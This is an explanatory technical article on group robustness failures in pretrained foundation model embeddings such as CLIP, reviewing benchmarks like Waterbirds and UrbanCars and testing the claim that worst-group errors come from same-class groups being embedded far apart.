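# Group robustness failures in pretrained foundation model embeddings

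## What is a group robustness failure in an embedding?

Group robustness is a classifier's ability to do well on every meaningful subgroup of its data, not only on the data as a whole. A model can score above 90% on a test set and still misclassify most members of a small subgroup, such as waterbirds on land or blond men in a collection of celebrity portraits. Early work studied networks trained on imbalanced datasets. Newer work studies foundation models, which their developers pretrain on broad data and other people reuse, often unchanged, for many tasks. These people mostly reuse the model's embeddings, where the same kind of failure occurs.

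### Embeddings and the distance between them

An embedding is the vector that a pretrained model outputs for one input. For an image it typically holds several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A single number in the list rarely means much by itself; the useful information lies in how the vectors sit relative to one another. The usual measure of that is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

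cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length drops out, so most pipelines rescale every embedding to length 1 first. For such unit vectors cosine similarity and ordinary (Euclidean) distance carry the same information:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45, a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0 to about 1.41. "Far apart" and "low cosine similarity" are therefore two names for one thing, at least for a single pair. (For averages over many pairs the exact conversion holds only for the squared distance.)

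Three model families recur in this literature. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training moves the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. SigLIP, from Google, also learns from images and captions with two encoders, but its training loss classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or not. The DINO family, from Meta, learns from images alone, and the basic model has no text encoder. One copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of another copy that receives a different crop of the same image.

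### Classifying with frozen embeddings

Several methods turn embeddings into a classifier without changing the model that produced them. Zero-shot classification takes the least work because it needs no training on the task. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a class embedding. The classifier then assigns each image to the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's own.

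The similarities for two classes can be very close. Suppose an image has cosine similarity 0.26 with "landbird" and 0.24 with "waterbird". To get probabilities, the standard method divides the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.01, the difference of 0.02 becomes an 88% probability for "landbird". The temperature affects how confident the output looks but never changes which class scores highest.

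A linear probe is a linear classifier that a user trains on the embeddings of labelled images, without prompts. It multiplies an embedding by a matrix of weights, with one column per class, and picks the class with the highest score. This works for both DINO and CLIP.

An adapter is a small network that transforms the embedding before classification. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, use one with two layers:

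f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ u)

Here W₁ reduces the embedding to a short vector (often 128 numbers), σ sets negative values to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to the original size. The zero-shot procedure then compares the transformed embedding with the same class embeddings as before. For CLIP's ResNet-50 version, the adapter has about 263,000 trainable weights, roughly 1% of the number in a standard ResNet-50.

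Probes and adapters learn from the task's training set, so a probe's failure on some group may come from that training set or from the embeddings. Zero-shot classification does not use the training set, so its failures can only come from the embeddings or the prompts.

### Groups, and how an average hides them

A group is a set of examples that share a class and something else. In the most common setup, which Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, state formally, the something else is an attribute, and a group is a pair of attribute value and class: (land background, waterbird). With acc(g) for the share of group g that a classifier gets right, and p(g) for the group's share of the data, the standard measures are:

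average accuracy = Σ p(g) · acc(g), summed over all groups

worst-group accuracy = the smallest acc(g)

accuracy gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

Papers often state the same definitions using error instead of accuracy, so the worst group is the one with the largest expected error.

Here is an invented classifier on 1,000 invented test images:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
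|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The average accuracy is 92% and the worst-group accuracy is 32%, a gap of 60 percentage points. If accuracy on a group that makes up 5% of the data falls from 100% to 0%, the average falls by only 5 points.

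The weights p(g) affect both the average and the gap. If each of the four groups counted equally, the average in the table would be 73.5% and the gap would shrink to 41.5 points, with the same predictions. Some benchmarks have a skewed training set and a balanced test set, so researchers have to choose which set's group shares to use as weights. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) weights the test accuracies on its bird benchmark by the groups' shares in the training set, which gives the higher average.

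Groups can be defined in three ways. The first uses a spurious attribute, which correlates with the class in some data without defining it, as water does with waterbirds. A minority group is then one whose attribute value is rare for its class in the training data. The second uses subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas within the class of apes. The third uses data sources. Zhang and Ré merge CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a later replication of it, so that each class contains images from two collections. The mistakes can differ between these kinds of group. A lake behind a landbird makes "waterbird" the likely wrong answer, whereas a misclassified gibbon need not be mistaken for any particular other animal.

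### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | What separates the groups | Groups | Training images, larger and smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4 | 1,057 waterbirds on water, 56 on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 4 | 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men |
| UrbanCars | Urban or country car | Background and a second object | 8 | Per class, 3,610 with both usual cues, 10 with neither |
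| Living-17 | 17 kinds of animal | Subclass | 68 | 1,076 and 1,009 |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing dataset and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure.

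CelebA consists of real portraits, each labelled for dozens of attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour as the class and the dataset's binary gender label as the spurious attribute. They kept the official splits because they could not create more real photographs of blond men by combining images, so the test set is skewed too.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues made the UrbanCars dataset, described in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object on the right. A sedan usually appears in an alley or at a crosswalk with something like a fire hydrant beside it, while a pickup truck usually appears on a forest or field road with a cow. The background and the second object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch it in only 0.25%. The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*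 (2023), gives 4,000 training images per class, which means only ten per class have both mismatches. Li and colleagues think worst-group accuracy is too coarse a measure for this dataset because it reflects only the groups in which both cues are unusual, so they also report the drop in accuracy for each cue separately.

Sources differ on the size of the UrbanCars test set. The supplement lists 500 images, while *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists 1,000. Since 500 images can't be split into eight equal groups, that number may be a count per class.

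Living-17 has no spurious attribute. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built it in *BREEDS* by merging fine classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 17 broader classes with four subclasses each. The class "ape", for example, contains gibbons, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees. In the original test, a model trains on two subclasses of each class and then has to classify images of the other two. Human annotators who had seen only the first two subclasses classified images of the unseen subclasses about as accurately as new images of the familiar ones.

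Zhang and Ré changed the setup so that all four subclasses appear in training and testing. Their appendix describes adding only 5% of the images from the held-out subclasses, but their table of group sizes implies nearly equal groups. If the table is right, Living-17 has no minority group. Chance alone will also push the worst-group figure for Living-17 down a little, because it is the minimum over 68 groups and ImageNet supplies only 50 test images for each.

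### Why the failure is puzzling here

A network trained on one of these datasets can fail on rare groups because it learns a shortcut that works for most of the training data. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training set right. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds until it fitted essentially every training image, including those from the rare groups. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. For CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars scored 98.5% on data with the usual mix of cues and 20.0% on the worst group.

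CLIP was not trained to sort waterbirds from landbirds on a set where 95% of the backgrounds match, so such training cannot explain failures in its zero-shot classification. Its pretraining data may include some of the original photographs, but would not include the labels or the skewed pairing of birds with pasted backgrounds. The paper that introduced CLIP also reported that the zero-shot model held up much better when the test data changed than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. Zhang and Ré point out that it is not obvious that such a model should fail in the way that trained networks do. They found that it can, with gaps of up to 80.7 points, even though they had chosen each prompt template for its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which should have made the results look better.

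One reply is that the web has correlations of its own, and Li and colleagues found one. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and so do carton pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images that other groups used to train their own versions of CLIP. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to the ImageNet test images, zero-shot accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points across the CLIP models they tested. So a model of this kind can learn a shortcut from web data alone, though this doesn't yet explain why an embedding would fail on gibbons.

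### The claim under examination

Zhang and Ré offer an explanation that covers all three sources of groups, based on where the model places the images. Under the zero-shot rule, the model classifies an image correctly when the image's embedding is closer to its own class embedding than to any other class embedding. They reason that if a class does well on average while one of its groups fails, some groups in the class must lie close to the class embedding and others far from it.

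Their next step concerns the distances among the images themselves. They hypothesise that where worst-group accuracy is poor, images of the same class but from different groups will also have low similarity to one another. The quantity to measure is the same-class similarity:

same-class similarity = the mean of cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) over all pairs i, j with the same class but different groups

For waterbirds, this means pairing each bird on water with each bird on land and averaging the cosine similarities. The two steps use different distances, one from image to prompt and the other from image to image, so a model could in principle do well on one and badly on the other. Zhang and Ré link them causally, claiming that poor robustness "results from groups in the same class being embedded far apart".

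## How large are the accuracy gaps, and do they go with distance between groups?

The claim about distance came from a survey of zero-shot accuracy in which Zhang and Ré ran 11 pretrained models on nine datasets. Seven were versions of CLIP, two were versions of CLOOB, a relative of CLIP with a different training loss, and two were GPT-Neo language models, which handle only text. Zero-shot classification works much the same way with GPT-Neo as with CLIP. The model embeds a comment or a review, and the classifier compares the result with the embedding of a short label such as "Not toxic".

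The table gives results for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the image datasets and for the larger GPT-Neo model on the two text datasets, CivilComments and Amazon. Zhang and Ré used group labels to choose their prompts, so a user without them should expect somewhat lower worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | What separates the groups | Worst group | Average | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 36.6% | 92.2% | 55.6 |
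| CelebA | Gender | 74.0% | 81.9% | 7.9 |
| Living-17 | Subclass | 6.0% | 86.7% | 80.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | Subclass | 6.0% | 72.3% | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | Data source | 31.4% | 69.8% | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | Data source | 39.1% | 69.9% | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | Demographic group mentioned | 16.0% | 74.8% | 58.8 |
| FMoW | World region | 10.5% | 13.2% | 2.7 |
| Amazon | Product category | 79.4% | 86.7% | 7.3 |

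Nonliving-26 is the equivalent of Living-17 with 26 classes of objects. Each of the two CIFAR datasets combines CIFAR-10 with a different replication of it. CivilComments involves detecting toxic comments, Amazon involves telling positive reviews from negative ones, and FMoW involves sorting satellite images into 62 types of building or land use.

A few of these numbers differ between parts of the paper. The preprint's introduction attributes the 6.0% to CelebA, but its tables give CelebA 74.0% and Living-17 6.0%. Zhang and Ré removed the mention of CelebA from the NeurIPS version, so the tables are right. The larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP also has a gap of 82.6 points on Living-17, which exceeds the 80.7 points that both abstracts give as the largest gap.

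Waterbirds has two sets of figures. An appendix table gives 49.8% on the worst group and 91.0% on average for the same model. The main table lists those same numbers for a method that blends zero-shot predictions with a linear probe, but Zhang and Ré report that no blend beat pure zero-shot classification on this dataset. The 49.8% is therefore probably a zero-shot result too, perhaps from another prompt. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is over 40 points in both sets.

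Newer measurements also show large gaps. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested a high-resolution version of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds and got an accuracy of 86.2% overall and 39.6% on the worst group. With the ordinary ViT-L/14, they got 96.5% and 74.7% on BAR, a dataset of six human actions, each with a typical setting. On BFFHQ, where the task is to judge age from faces and the spurious attribute is demographic, the figures were 70.7% and 37.6%.

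### Other causes of a large gap

A large accuracy gap doesn't by itself mean that the groups within a class are far apart in the embedding space. A classifier that hardly ever outputs "toxic" will get nearly all toxic comments wrong, whoever they mention, so its worst group will be a toxic one. The gap will be large even if all toxic comments are close together. Ruling this out would require comparing groups within a class, but the published tables give only the minimum and average accuracy over all groups.

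On UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP scored 0.0% on the worst group and 50.0% overall, about what random guessing would score on two equally common classes. Because this classifier doesn't work in general, its 0.0% is weak evidence about differences between groups.

Zhang and Ré found noticeable gaps on every dataset except FMoW and Amazon, the only two whose groups each contain multiple classes. A group in FMoW, for example, is all the images from one region, whatever building they show. If the model fails on one class worldwide, every region's accuracy drops by a similar amount and the gap barely changes. In the other seven datasets, each group belongs to a single class, so a class-wide failure can show up as a group failure. FMoW's average accuracy is also only 13.2%, so its gap cannot exceed 13.2 points.

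Little separates the datasets that show the pattern from those that don't. Amazon's accuracy gap is 7.3 percentage points and CelebA's is 7.9. Amazon looks slightly worse when error rates are compared, since its worst group has 1.55 times the average error rate and CelebA's has 1.44 times.

Living-17 has the biggest gap in the table, but part of it must be due to chance, since the worst-group figure is the lowest accuracy among 68 subclasses with only 50 test images each. The worst-group accuracy of 6.0% means three correct images. If all 68 subclasses had a true accuracy of 86.7%, the lowest score in a typical test would still be about 74%. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap of about 12 points, which leaves nearly 70 unexplained.

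At least one subclass almost certainly has very low accuracy. If every subclass had a true accuracy of 25%, there would be only about a 3% chance that any of them would have three or fewer images classified correctly.

With an average accuracy of 86.7% on Living-17, anywhere from one to nine of the 68 equal subclasses could have accuracy as low as 6%. A single one would lower the average by a bit over one point and account for about a tenth of all errors. The 80.7-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how widespread the failure is, and it isn't comparable with the 55.6-point gap on Waterbirds, where the failing group is one of only four.

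Prompt wording accounts for a good part of the gap on the subclass datasets. When Zhang and Ré included the group in the prompt, as in "a waterbird on a land background", worst-group accuracy rose from 6.0% to 30.0% on Living-17 and from 6.0% to 56.0% on Nonliving-26, though it fell slightly on CelebA, from 74.0% to 70.8%. The new prompts didn't change the image embeddings or the distances between them, so those distances can't account for the gains of 24 and 50 points. The distances may still matter for the failures that remained.

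### Ways of measuring the distance

Besides same-class similarity, Zhang and Ré used the alignment loss, which is the mean Euclidean distance over the same pairs:

alignment loss = the mean of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ over all pairs i, j with the same class but different groups

For embeddings of length 1, the cosine similarity between two embeddings determines their distance, so the two measures carry nearly the same information. If both correlate with accuracy, those correlations count as one finding. For embeddings of other lengths, the alignment loss also grows with vector length, even when the angles stay the same.

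Neither measure separates the distance between groups from the spread inside them. A class of very varied photographs will have low same-class similarity even if its groups are thoroughly mixed together. Comparing the mean embedding of each group gets around this. Let m_A and m_B be the means of groups A and B, and let s_AB be the mean cosine between an image from A and an image from B. For unit-length embeddings, s_AB equals the dot product m_A · m_B, because averaging all the pairwise dot products gives the same result as multiplying the averages. In the same way, ‖m_A‖² equals s_AA, the mean cosine within group A. (This counts each image's pairing with itself, which hardly matters in a large group.) It follows that

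‖m_A − m_B‖² = s_AA + s_BB − 2 s_AB

Same-class similarity can't distinguish a diverse class from one made up of two tight, well-separated clusters. For example, two hypothetical classes could both have a same-class similarity of 0.60. In the first, the mean cosine within each group is also 0.60, so the squared distance between the group means is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. The groups have the same centre, and the class is diverse. In the second, the mean cosine within each group is 0.90, so the squared distance is 0.90 + 0.90 − 1.20 = 0.60. The group means are therefore 0.77 apart, and each group forms its own cluster.

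Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, use the squared distance between group means, divided by the number of coordinates and averaged over the classes. They also note its limits. Two groups can have the same mean and still occupy different regions, for example if one group forms two clusters on either side of the other. The measure also depends on scale. Doubling every embedding quadruples it, even though a classifier with weights half as large would make the same predictions.

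They also warn against comparing all images that have an attribute with all images that lack it, regardless of class. In the Waterbirds training set, most images with water backgrounds show waterbirds and most with land backgrounds show landbirds, so the distance between the two sets of images partly reflects the type of bird.

All of these measures need a baseline, because low similarity between members of a class is common. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that in SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, many pairs of images from the same class were less similar than some pairs from different classes. This finding doesn't involve minority groups or spurious attributes. A same-class similarity of 0.6, for example, means little without the within-group and between-class similarities from the same model.

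### The correlation that Zhang and Ré found

Zhang and Ré's main evidence for the link is a plot for several CLIP models, covering both the original embeddings and embeddings transformed by adapters. Worst-group accuracy was higher when same-class similarity was higher and alignment loss was lower. Standard adapter training sometimes failed to bring the groups closer together, notably on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy was poor in those cases.

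The adapters make the correlation look stronger as evidence than it is. Adapter training pulls the embedding of each image towards its class embedding, and two vectors that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. If two images each have cosine t with the class embedding (for t of at least 0), their cosine with one another is at least

2t² − 1

For t = 0.9 this is 0.62. An adapter that learns to place every group near the right class embedding will therefore raise both worst-group accuracy and same-class similarity. The two would rise together in the plot even if distance between groups had not contributed to the original failure.

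The original embeddings are a fairer test because nobody trained them on these tasks. As *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* notes, image and text embeddings cluster in two separate regions, so cosines between an image and a prompt tend to be low. For t = 0.25, the bound is −0.875, which allows almost any arrangement of the images. Images can all match a prompt equally well and still be far from one another, so the claim that images far from the prompt are also far from each other needs separate evidence.

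Cosine similarities can also be misleading when comparing different models. If a model places all its images in a narrow cone, every pair will have a high cosine similarity, including pairs from different classes, so its same-class similarity will look good for reasons unrelated to groups. A better model may also show no visible change in these distributions. SigLIP2 is better than SigLIP, but their histograms of same-class and cross-class similarity looked much the same.

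In the plot, low same-class similarity accompanies low worst-group accuracy across these models and adapters. This supports a weaker claim than Zhang and Ré's, which is that poor robustness "results from" the distance. Showing that would require a case where the distance changes and everything else stays fixed.

### How far apart the UrbanCars groups are

The most detailed direct measurement comes from Mertia and colleagues. They used frozen embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14 and the UrbanCars dataset, where both the background and a second object usually match the car. They computed the mean cosine for pairs of images that differ in background or in class:

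| Pair of images | Mean cosine | Corresponding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same background | 0.630 | 0.860 |
| Same class, different background | 0.589 | 0.907 |
| Different class, same background | 0.584 | 0.912 |

Changing the background lowers the similarity by 0.041, and changing the class lowers it by 0.046. The background therefore affects the embedding almost as much as the class the classifier is supposed to recognise.

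An image from a minority group is, on average, almost as similar to images of the other class with the same background as it is to images of its own class with a different background. For example, an urban car on a forest road has an average similarity of about 0.589 to urban cars in the city and about 0.584 to country cars on forest roads. Average similarity to other images is therefore almost no help in classifying it correctly.

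The effect of class may be even smaller than the table suggests. Mertia and colleagues describe the third row as changing only the class, but the second object probably changes too. The object matches the car in 95% of training images, so two cars of different classes have the same kind of object in only 9.5% of pairs. The published averages also suggest that the object was free to vary. Among same-class pairs, 90.5% share a background and 9.5% don't, and weighting 0.630 and 0.589 by those shares gives 0.626, the mean Mertia and colleagues report for all same-class training pairs. If the object did vary, part of the 0.046 drop for class comes from the object. That drop is only 0.005 larger than the drop for background, so if the object accounts for more than 0.005 of it, class has a smaller effect than background.

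Whether these groups are "far apart" depends on the comparison. The distances in the table barely differ, since two random images with the same class and background are already 0.860 apart. Applying the formula for group means takes out that spread and gives a distance of about 0.29 between the two backgrounds within a class, and about 0.30 between the two classes on the same background. (This assumes that the rare groups are as tightly packed as the common ones. Over 99% of the pairs behind the 0.630 have the usual background, so that number doesn't settle it.)

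Two groups can be easy to tell apart along one direction even when the average distance between them is modest. The distance here is 0.29, compared with a spread of 0.860 within a group, but that spread is shared among 768 dimensions. If it were equal in all of them, the standard deviation in any one direction would be about 0.02, and a shift of 0.29 would be 13 times that. Real embeddings spread much less evenly, so the true ratio is surely lower.

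Similarity carries some information about class. Over all training pairs, the mean cosine similarity is 0.626 within a class and 0.551 between classes. A random same-class pair is more similar than a random cross-class pair 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Much of that advantage must come from the usual backgrounds and objects, which members of the same class nearly always share.

Mertia and colleagues also measured where images that break the usual pairing lie along the class direction, and found that they are on average 47% of the way to the opposite class. This figure isn't fully independent of the similarities above, because the class means are computed mostly from images with the usual cues, so the line between them also runs partly from city to country.

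Averages can hide what happens among the closest pairs, where a classifier is most likely to confuse two images. With 4,000 training images in each class, there are 16.0 million cross-class pairs. Mertia and colleagues selected the 986 pairs above a similarity threshold, about one pair in 16,000, and checked what each pair had in common:

| The two images share | All cross-class pairs | The 986 most similar |
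|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Second object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both cues | 0.9% | 47.6% |

Of the most similar pairs, 94.8% share at least one spurious attribute, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. This share rises steadily with the similarity threshold, so the result doesn't depend on one particular cut-off. Pairs that share both attributes are about 50 times as common among the most similar pairs as among all pairs.

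Cars of different classes that are near neighbours almost always share a background or object, but sharing one rarely makes them near neighbours. Of the about 2.9 million cross-class pairs that share such a cue, only about 935, or one in 3,100, are in the selection.

These measurements support the distance explanation better than the correlation across models does, because they come from frozen embeddings and include comparison figures, which same-class similarity lacks. But UrbanCars images are composites with a pasted car and a pasted object, and the values 0.630, 0.589 and 0.584 come from a single model. They also don't show how accuracy changes with distance.

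### The same distance with different accuracy

Deng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA and Waterbirds with six methods, and recorded worst-group accuracy and the squared distance between group means within each class. Their results allow a rough check of whether accuracy is related to the distance between groups. The networks were trained on the benchmarks themselves and were not frozen foundation models, so the results are evidence about this link in general, but only indirect evidence about CLIP.

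| Training method | CelebA squared distance | CelebA worst group | Waterbirds squared distance | Waterbirds worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.018 | 49.1% | 0.027 | 79.0% |
| LfF (extra weight on examples that are hard for a biased network) | 0.082 | 55.9% | 0.158 | 79.4% |
| DebiAN (a second network searches for biases) | 0.060 | 62.6% | 0.116 | 80.1% |
| JTT (extra weight on a first network's mistakes) | 0.008 | 80.2% | 0.013 | 80.8% |
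| DFR (new last layer trained on balanced groups) | 0.018 | 81.3% | 0.026 | 91.3% |
| GroupDRO (lowers the worst group's training loss) | 0.019 | 88.0% | 0.024 | 88.8% |

Distance does not predict accuracy well here. Based on the square roots of the table's values, the groups were about twice as far apart under LfF and DebiAN as under ordinary training, yet both methods had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains were 7 and 14 points on CelebA, but about a point or less on Waterbirds, which is too small to mean much.

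Some of this may be an artefact of scale. LfF and DebiAN also used a different optimiser, and if their networks produce longer vectors, that alone will make their distances larger. Deng and colleagues don't treat the measure as proof that a network has lost the attribute.

The comparison between ordinary training and DFR is more convincing. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes it, and then fits a new last layer on data with balanced groups. As expected, the distances are practically the same as under ordinary training, but worst-group accuracy is 32 points higher on CelebA and 12 points higher on Waterbirds. The two rows come from separate training runs, so the networks aren't identical. Still, a 32-point difference in accuracy with practically no difference in distance suggests that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on where the classifier draws its boundary. The prompts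 that raised accuracy on Living-17 support this, since they also changed the classifier but not the image embeddings.

### Distance from the prompt

In zero-shot classification the class embeddings set the boundary, so some recent work measures how far each group is from its prompt. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) does this for Waterbirds with a Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a group spreads in each direction. If δ is the offset from the group's mean to the class embedding and Σ is the group's covariance matrix, the standard form is

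distance² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

An offset counts for less along directions where the group varies more. Because the embeddings lie on a sphere, the method first projects them onto a flat space that touches the sphere at the group's mean. The paper concludes that the water background dominates the match between prompts and groups, and that CLIP therefore favours groups with the usual background.

This measure is closer to the zero-shot decision than same-class similarity is, because it includes the prompt. But it differs from the actual decision rule, which uses plain cosine similarity and ignores how spread out each group is. The general separation between images and texts adds to every group's offset, so only the differences between groups are informative.

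*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) splits an image's patches into an object segment and a background segment, then computes the mean cosine similarity between each segment and a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird". It describes an inversion in which the background aligns strongly with the class prompt, and attributes this to web captions that name a bird when the photograph also shows water.

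That result may be circular. On datasets where the background is the expected spurious attribute, the method sorts patches into two clusters and treats the one *less* similar to the prompt as the object, so the background will come out as more similar whatever the model has learned. The inversion is evidence about CLIP only if something other than the prompt, such as a hand-drawn outline of the bird, determines which patches are the object.

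## When does distance between groups lead to wrong predictions?

A zero-shot classifier compares each image embedding with the text embedding of each class, so its errors depend on both. A small additive model with invented numbers illustrates this dependence, though real embeddings follow it only roughly.

### An additive model

Write the embedding of an image as

u = yα c + aβ s + r

Here c and s are perpendicular unit vectors in the class and attribute directions. For Waterbirds, y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, while a is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. α and β measure how far the class and the attribute move the embedding. The remainder r contains everything else, such as pose and lighting. Suppose for now that r has the same mean in every group and that this mean does not shift the embedding toward either class.

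If we leave out that shared mean, waterbirds on water have the mean embedding αc + βs and waterbirds on land have αc − βs. The difference is 2βs, so groups of the same class lie 2β apart. Likewise, the two classes lie 2α apart on either background.

The decision depends on the difference between the two class embeddings, w = t(waterbird) − t(landbird). The classifier picks "waterbird" when w · u is positive. If w has component p along the class direction and q along the attribute direction, the average score of a group is

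w · u = αp y + βq a

Multiplying by y turns this into a margin, which is positive when the classifier gets the group's average image right:

usual pairing (a = y): αp + βq

rare pairing (a = −y): αp − βq

Predictions for the minority groups are correct only if αp exceeds βq. The distance between groups gives only one of these four quantities, β.

| α | β | p | q | Distance between same-class groups | Margin, usual pairing | Margin, rare pairing |
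|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.15 | −0.03 |

The distance between groups alone doesn't show whether a classifier will fail on the minority groups. The first two rows use the same images with different prompts, and only the classifier using the second pair of prompts fails on those groups. In the third row, the groups are five times closer together, but the classifier still fails because its prompts differ mostly in background.

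Distance between groups can cause wrong predictions when q is positive, but not when q is zero. With the second row's prompts, the minority groups are misclassified once β exceeds 0.4, which corresponds to a distance of 0.8.

Average accuracy can favour prompts that do worse on rare images. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2. The first pair of prompts then gets 94.5% of usual images and 86.4% of rare ones right, and the second gets 99.7% and 38.2%. If 95% of images have the usual pairing, average accuracy is 94.1% for the first pair and 96.6% for the second, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the second.

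For a sense of scale, changing the attribute lowers the mean cosine between images by 2β² in this model, and changing the class lowers it by 2α². The drops of 0.041 and 0.046 on UrbanCars would make β about 0.14 and α about 0.15. Minority images there would come out right on average as long as q stayed below about 1.06 times p. (UrbanCars has a second spurious attribute, which would add another term.)

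If the average remainder favours one class, it adds a constant b to every score, which helps that class and hurts the other regardless of the background. A large enough b makes the classifier give the same answer for every image. That would produce zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on UrbanCars, which is 50% overall and 0% on the worst group.

The condition still holds when c and s are not at right angles, provided p and q stand for w · c and w · s. Additivity is a stronger assumption. *PRISM* (2025) treats the image embedding as an unknown function of a core part and a spurious part, so a background could change how the bird itself appears in the embedding. The scatter may also differ between groups, in which case two groups with the same margin can have different accuracies. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* argues that CLIP embeddings form ellipsoids and that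 plain cosine similarity leaves out terms that depend on their shape.

### When the classifier learns from skewed data

The same trade-off governs trained linear classifiers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula for the worst group's error. They assume that each group's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, that the class difference is the same on every background, and that the background difference is the same in every class. In the notation above, and with q positive, their result is

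worst-group error = Φ((βq − αp) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Park and colleagues present each term as a magnitude times an alignment with the classifier. The magnitude cancels when the two are multiplied out, so the distance has no effect of its own apart from its product with the classifier's weight.

Training changes the picture because the weights then depend on the distances. Park and colleagues consider training data that contain practically no rare pairings. The best linear classifier for such data points along the combined class and attribute difference, after an adjustment for the spread in each direction. If the spread is equal in all directions, p and q are proportional to α and β, and the condition αp > βq becomes

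α² > β²

The distances determine whether this classifier gets the unseen groups right on average. It does so only if the classes are further apart than the groups within a class, so it fails when α = 0.3 and β = 0.5. Real training sets usually include some minority examples, and real embeddings spread unevenly, which also affects the weights a probe learns. Even so, the distance explanation is better supported for probes trained on heavily skewed data than for zero-shot classification, where the prompts fix p and q in advance.

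### Distance from the class embedding

Zhang and Ré base their explanation on how far each group lies from its own class embedding, but the prediction depends on the difference between an image's similarities to its own class and to the other class. For example, an image with cosine similarities of 0.22 to its own class and 0.19 to the other has a larger margin (0.03) than an image with 0.26 and 0.24 (0.02), even though it is further from its own class embedding.

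Their next step, from distance to the prompt to distance between images, follows partly from geometry, because two groups' mean scores can differ only if their mean embeddings do. The score changes by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance an embedding moves, so if the mean scores differ by D, the mean embeddings must be at least D / ‖w‖ apart.

The distance needed between groups can be very small. For example, two class embeddings with a cosine of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. With these embeddings, if one group has an average margin of +0.02 and another −0.02, the group means need to be only about 0.06 apart. By comparison, two random UrbanCars images of the same class and background are typically about 0.86 apart.

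### The Correct-N-Contrast bound

The theoretical result that Zhang and Ré cite comes from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, an earlier paper by a team that includes them both. It concerns networks with a linear final layer. For each class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B C₁ · (alignment loss) + C₂ √(8 log(k/δ) / n)

The loss is the penalty that training minimises. B limits the size of the final layer's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has k groups, and the smallest has n examples. The alignment loss here applies to the two groups in the class that are furthest apart.

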